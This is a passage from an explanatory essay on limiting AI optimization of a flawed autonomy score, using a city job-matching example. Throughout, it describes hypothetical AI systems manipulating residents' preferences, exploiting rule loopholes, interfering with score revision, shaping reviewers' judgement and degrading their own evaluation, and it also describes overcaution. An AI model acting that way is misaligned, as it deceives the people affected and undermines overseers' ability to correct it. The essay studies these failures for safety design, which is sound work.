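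A quantilizer is good at avoiding rare disasters. Suppose it draws from the best-scoring 1% of the plans that human careers advisers might propose, and one plan in a million is disastrous. Even if every disastrous plan scores well, the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 10,000. But an AI that made 10,000 such decisions a year could have about a 63% chance of picking at least one. A quantilizer also protects poorly against common faults. If 2% of ordinary plans involve one-sided persuasion and such plans score well, they could fill all of the top 1%.

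A satisficer has a similar weakness. If the city asks for 90% of applicants to get their first choice, and the AI happens to consider persuading applicants before it considers adding college places, it will settle on persuasion.

Limiting optimization also reduces performance. Google DeepMind doesn't expect the safeguard to be worth that loss, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. Marklund and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that even if designers convey very little about what they want, some proxy combined with the right amount of optimization does better than an AI that knows nothing about the world or people's preferences. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a good amount exists, but not how to find it. In the table of levels, the AI would have to stop when options reach about 5.7, and the designers couldn't identify that point from the score.

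#### A limit instead of a target

Designers could give the AI some other job, such as matching people with employers, and treat autonomy as a limit on how it does that job. Carlsmith compares asking an image system to recognize cats with asking it to produce the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat can be good enough for the first task but not for the second, because only the second involves searching for the extreme cases where the concept fails. He suspects that rules against certain kinds of action tolerate errors better than long-term goals do, for much the same reason. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

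This limit would remove the incentive to pad lists and rule out the most obvious deceptions. But the AI's other goals would give it reasons to get around the limit. Carlsmith calls the main difficulty the "nearest unblocked neighbor", where an AI forbidden to do one harmful thing finds a similar thing that the rule doesn't cover. In the city, it might leave every job open but let four of them pay less than the rent.

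*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows how the gaps arise. In its proof, truthfulness has so much weight that an AI can always improve on a policy that involves lying. But a truthful message can still leave out crucial information, so the paper also restricts irreversible actions that a person hasn't approved.

Each rule also needs the right weight, because the AI will break a rule that is too light when enough is at stake, and a rule that is too heavy may make it too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake. By itself, a rule against reducing anyone's autonomy also doesn't require the AI to help the woman whose only possible employer is a cannery. And an AI that follows this rule won't lie to one resident, even if the lie would stop a dishonest employer from deceiving five others.

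#### More measures, and doubt about all of them

Adding understanding to the score in the three-attribute example limits the damage. The AI then raises options and understanding to about 7 each, and independence falls to 0. The total is 14.1, which is higher than the 9.9 reached when the score covered only options but still below the starting value of 15. A score based on the lowest of several measures would also stop the AI from offsetting a terrible result on one measure with an excellent result on another.

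But a single change can make several measures inaccurate at once. If the AI persuades a resident that bookkeeping is her calling, she may report that she has enough options, understands them well and made her own choice. The number of things to measure can also grow faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an AI uses and many pairs of tools need checking. If every pair needs checking, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050.

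An AI could instead remain uncertain about which definition of autonomy is right. Its designers would then have to specify how it should act on that uncertainty, and averaging the scores from each definition, weighted by its probability, is a poor way. Suppose the AI is 99% confident that autonomy depends on the number of different kinds of job, and 1% confident that it depends on the number of entries. The warehouse list scores 1 on the first definition and 5,000 on the second, while the list of real jobs scores 5 on both. The warehouse list wins on average, by about 51 to 5, because the less likely definition can produce much larger scores.

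A cautious AI that judged each list by its lower score would choose the real jobs. But an extremely cautious AI would do very little, because almost every helpful action looks bad under some definition. Requiring approval from every self a person could become causes the same problem. The AI would also miss any error that all its definitions shared. And if it could resolve its doubts by asking people, it would have a reason to influence their answers, unless its designers had removed that incentive.

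#### Comparison with doing nothing

If the AI must leave everything outside its score unchanged, it can't sacrifice those things to raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the score correctly values the attributes it covers.

In the three-attribute example, however, this rule would stop the AI from doing anything. Understanding and independence, at 7 each, already use 98 of the 99 units of resources, which leaves options at 1. With 123 units, the AI could raise options to 5 without lowering the other two, for a total of 19. The rule works well when there are unused or new resources, but badly when any improvement requires a trade-off.

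If the rule covered people's preferences, it would protect the nursing applicants, but it would also forbid much good teaching, as would any ban on changing what people want. The AI would have to know which attributes to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the list to be long and partly unknown. The AI could also follow the rule and still do nothing while people lost real choices. A resident whose wages were going to fall below her rent anyway is no worse off than she would have been without the AI.

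#### Revision by people the system has not shaped

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when people regularly change the score. At the start of the example, a unit of resources improves options about seven times as much as it would improve understanding or independence, so the designers are right to reward options. If they check often, they can stop the AI near the second row of the table, when the three attributes are equally worth improving.

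The guarantee holds only if the AI uses any resources it saves by destroying something, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change the score. If the AI can waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

This remedy is undermined if the AI has shaped people's preferences, because the people who check its work may be among those it has changed. The city could bring in reviewers from another city that doesn't use the system, and compare what residents of the two cities want. Suppose 30% of 1,000 school-leavers in the other city want to be nurses, against 10% of 1,000 similar school-leavers here. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the reviewers would still have to find out whether the AI caused it and whether it did so by fair means. A control group inside the city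 would be less useful, since its members would read the same news and attend the same schools as everyone else there.

Outside review is slow, and outsiders may misunderstand local life or bring their own prejudices. They may also have to overrule thousands of people who sincerely say they are happy, which is paternalism even if justified. A reviewer who values only happiness might see no reason to intervene.

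In theory, revision works best when combined with a limit on side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people repeatedly choose the two attributes where a trade-off would help most, and the AI leaves everything else unchanged, the process reaches the best possible outcome. The reviewers would still need to know what all the attributes were. Even a panel whose own judgement was free would leave independence off its list if it had never thought about where people's preferences come from.

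A capable AI might also influence the panel. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of ability, an AI moves from exploiting gaps in its evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. The city's AI could begin to shape the reviewers' judgement if it wrote the reports they read.
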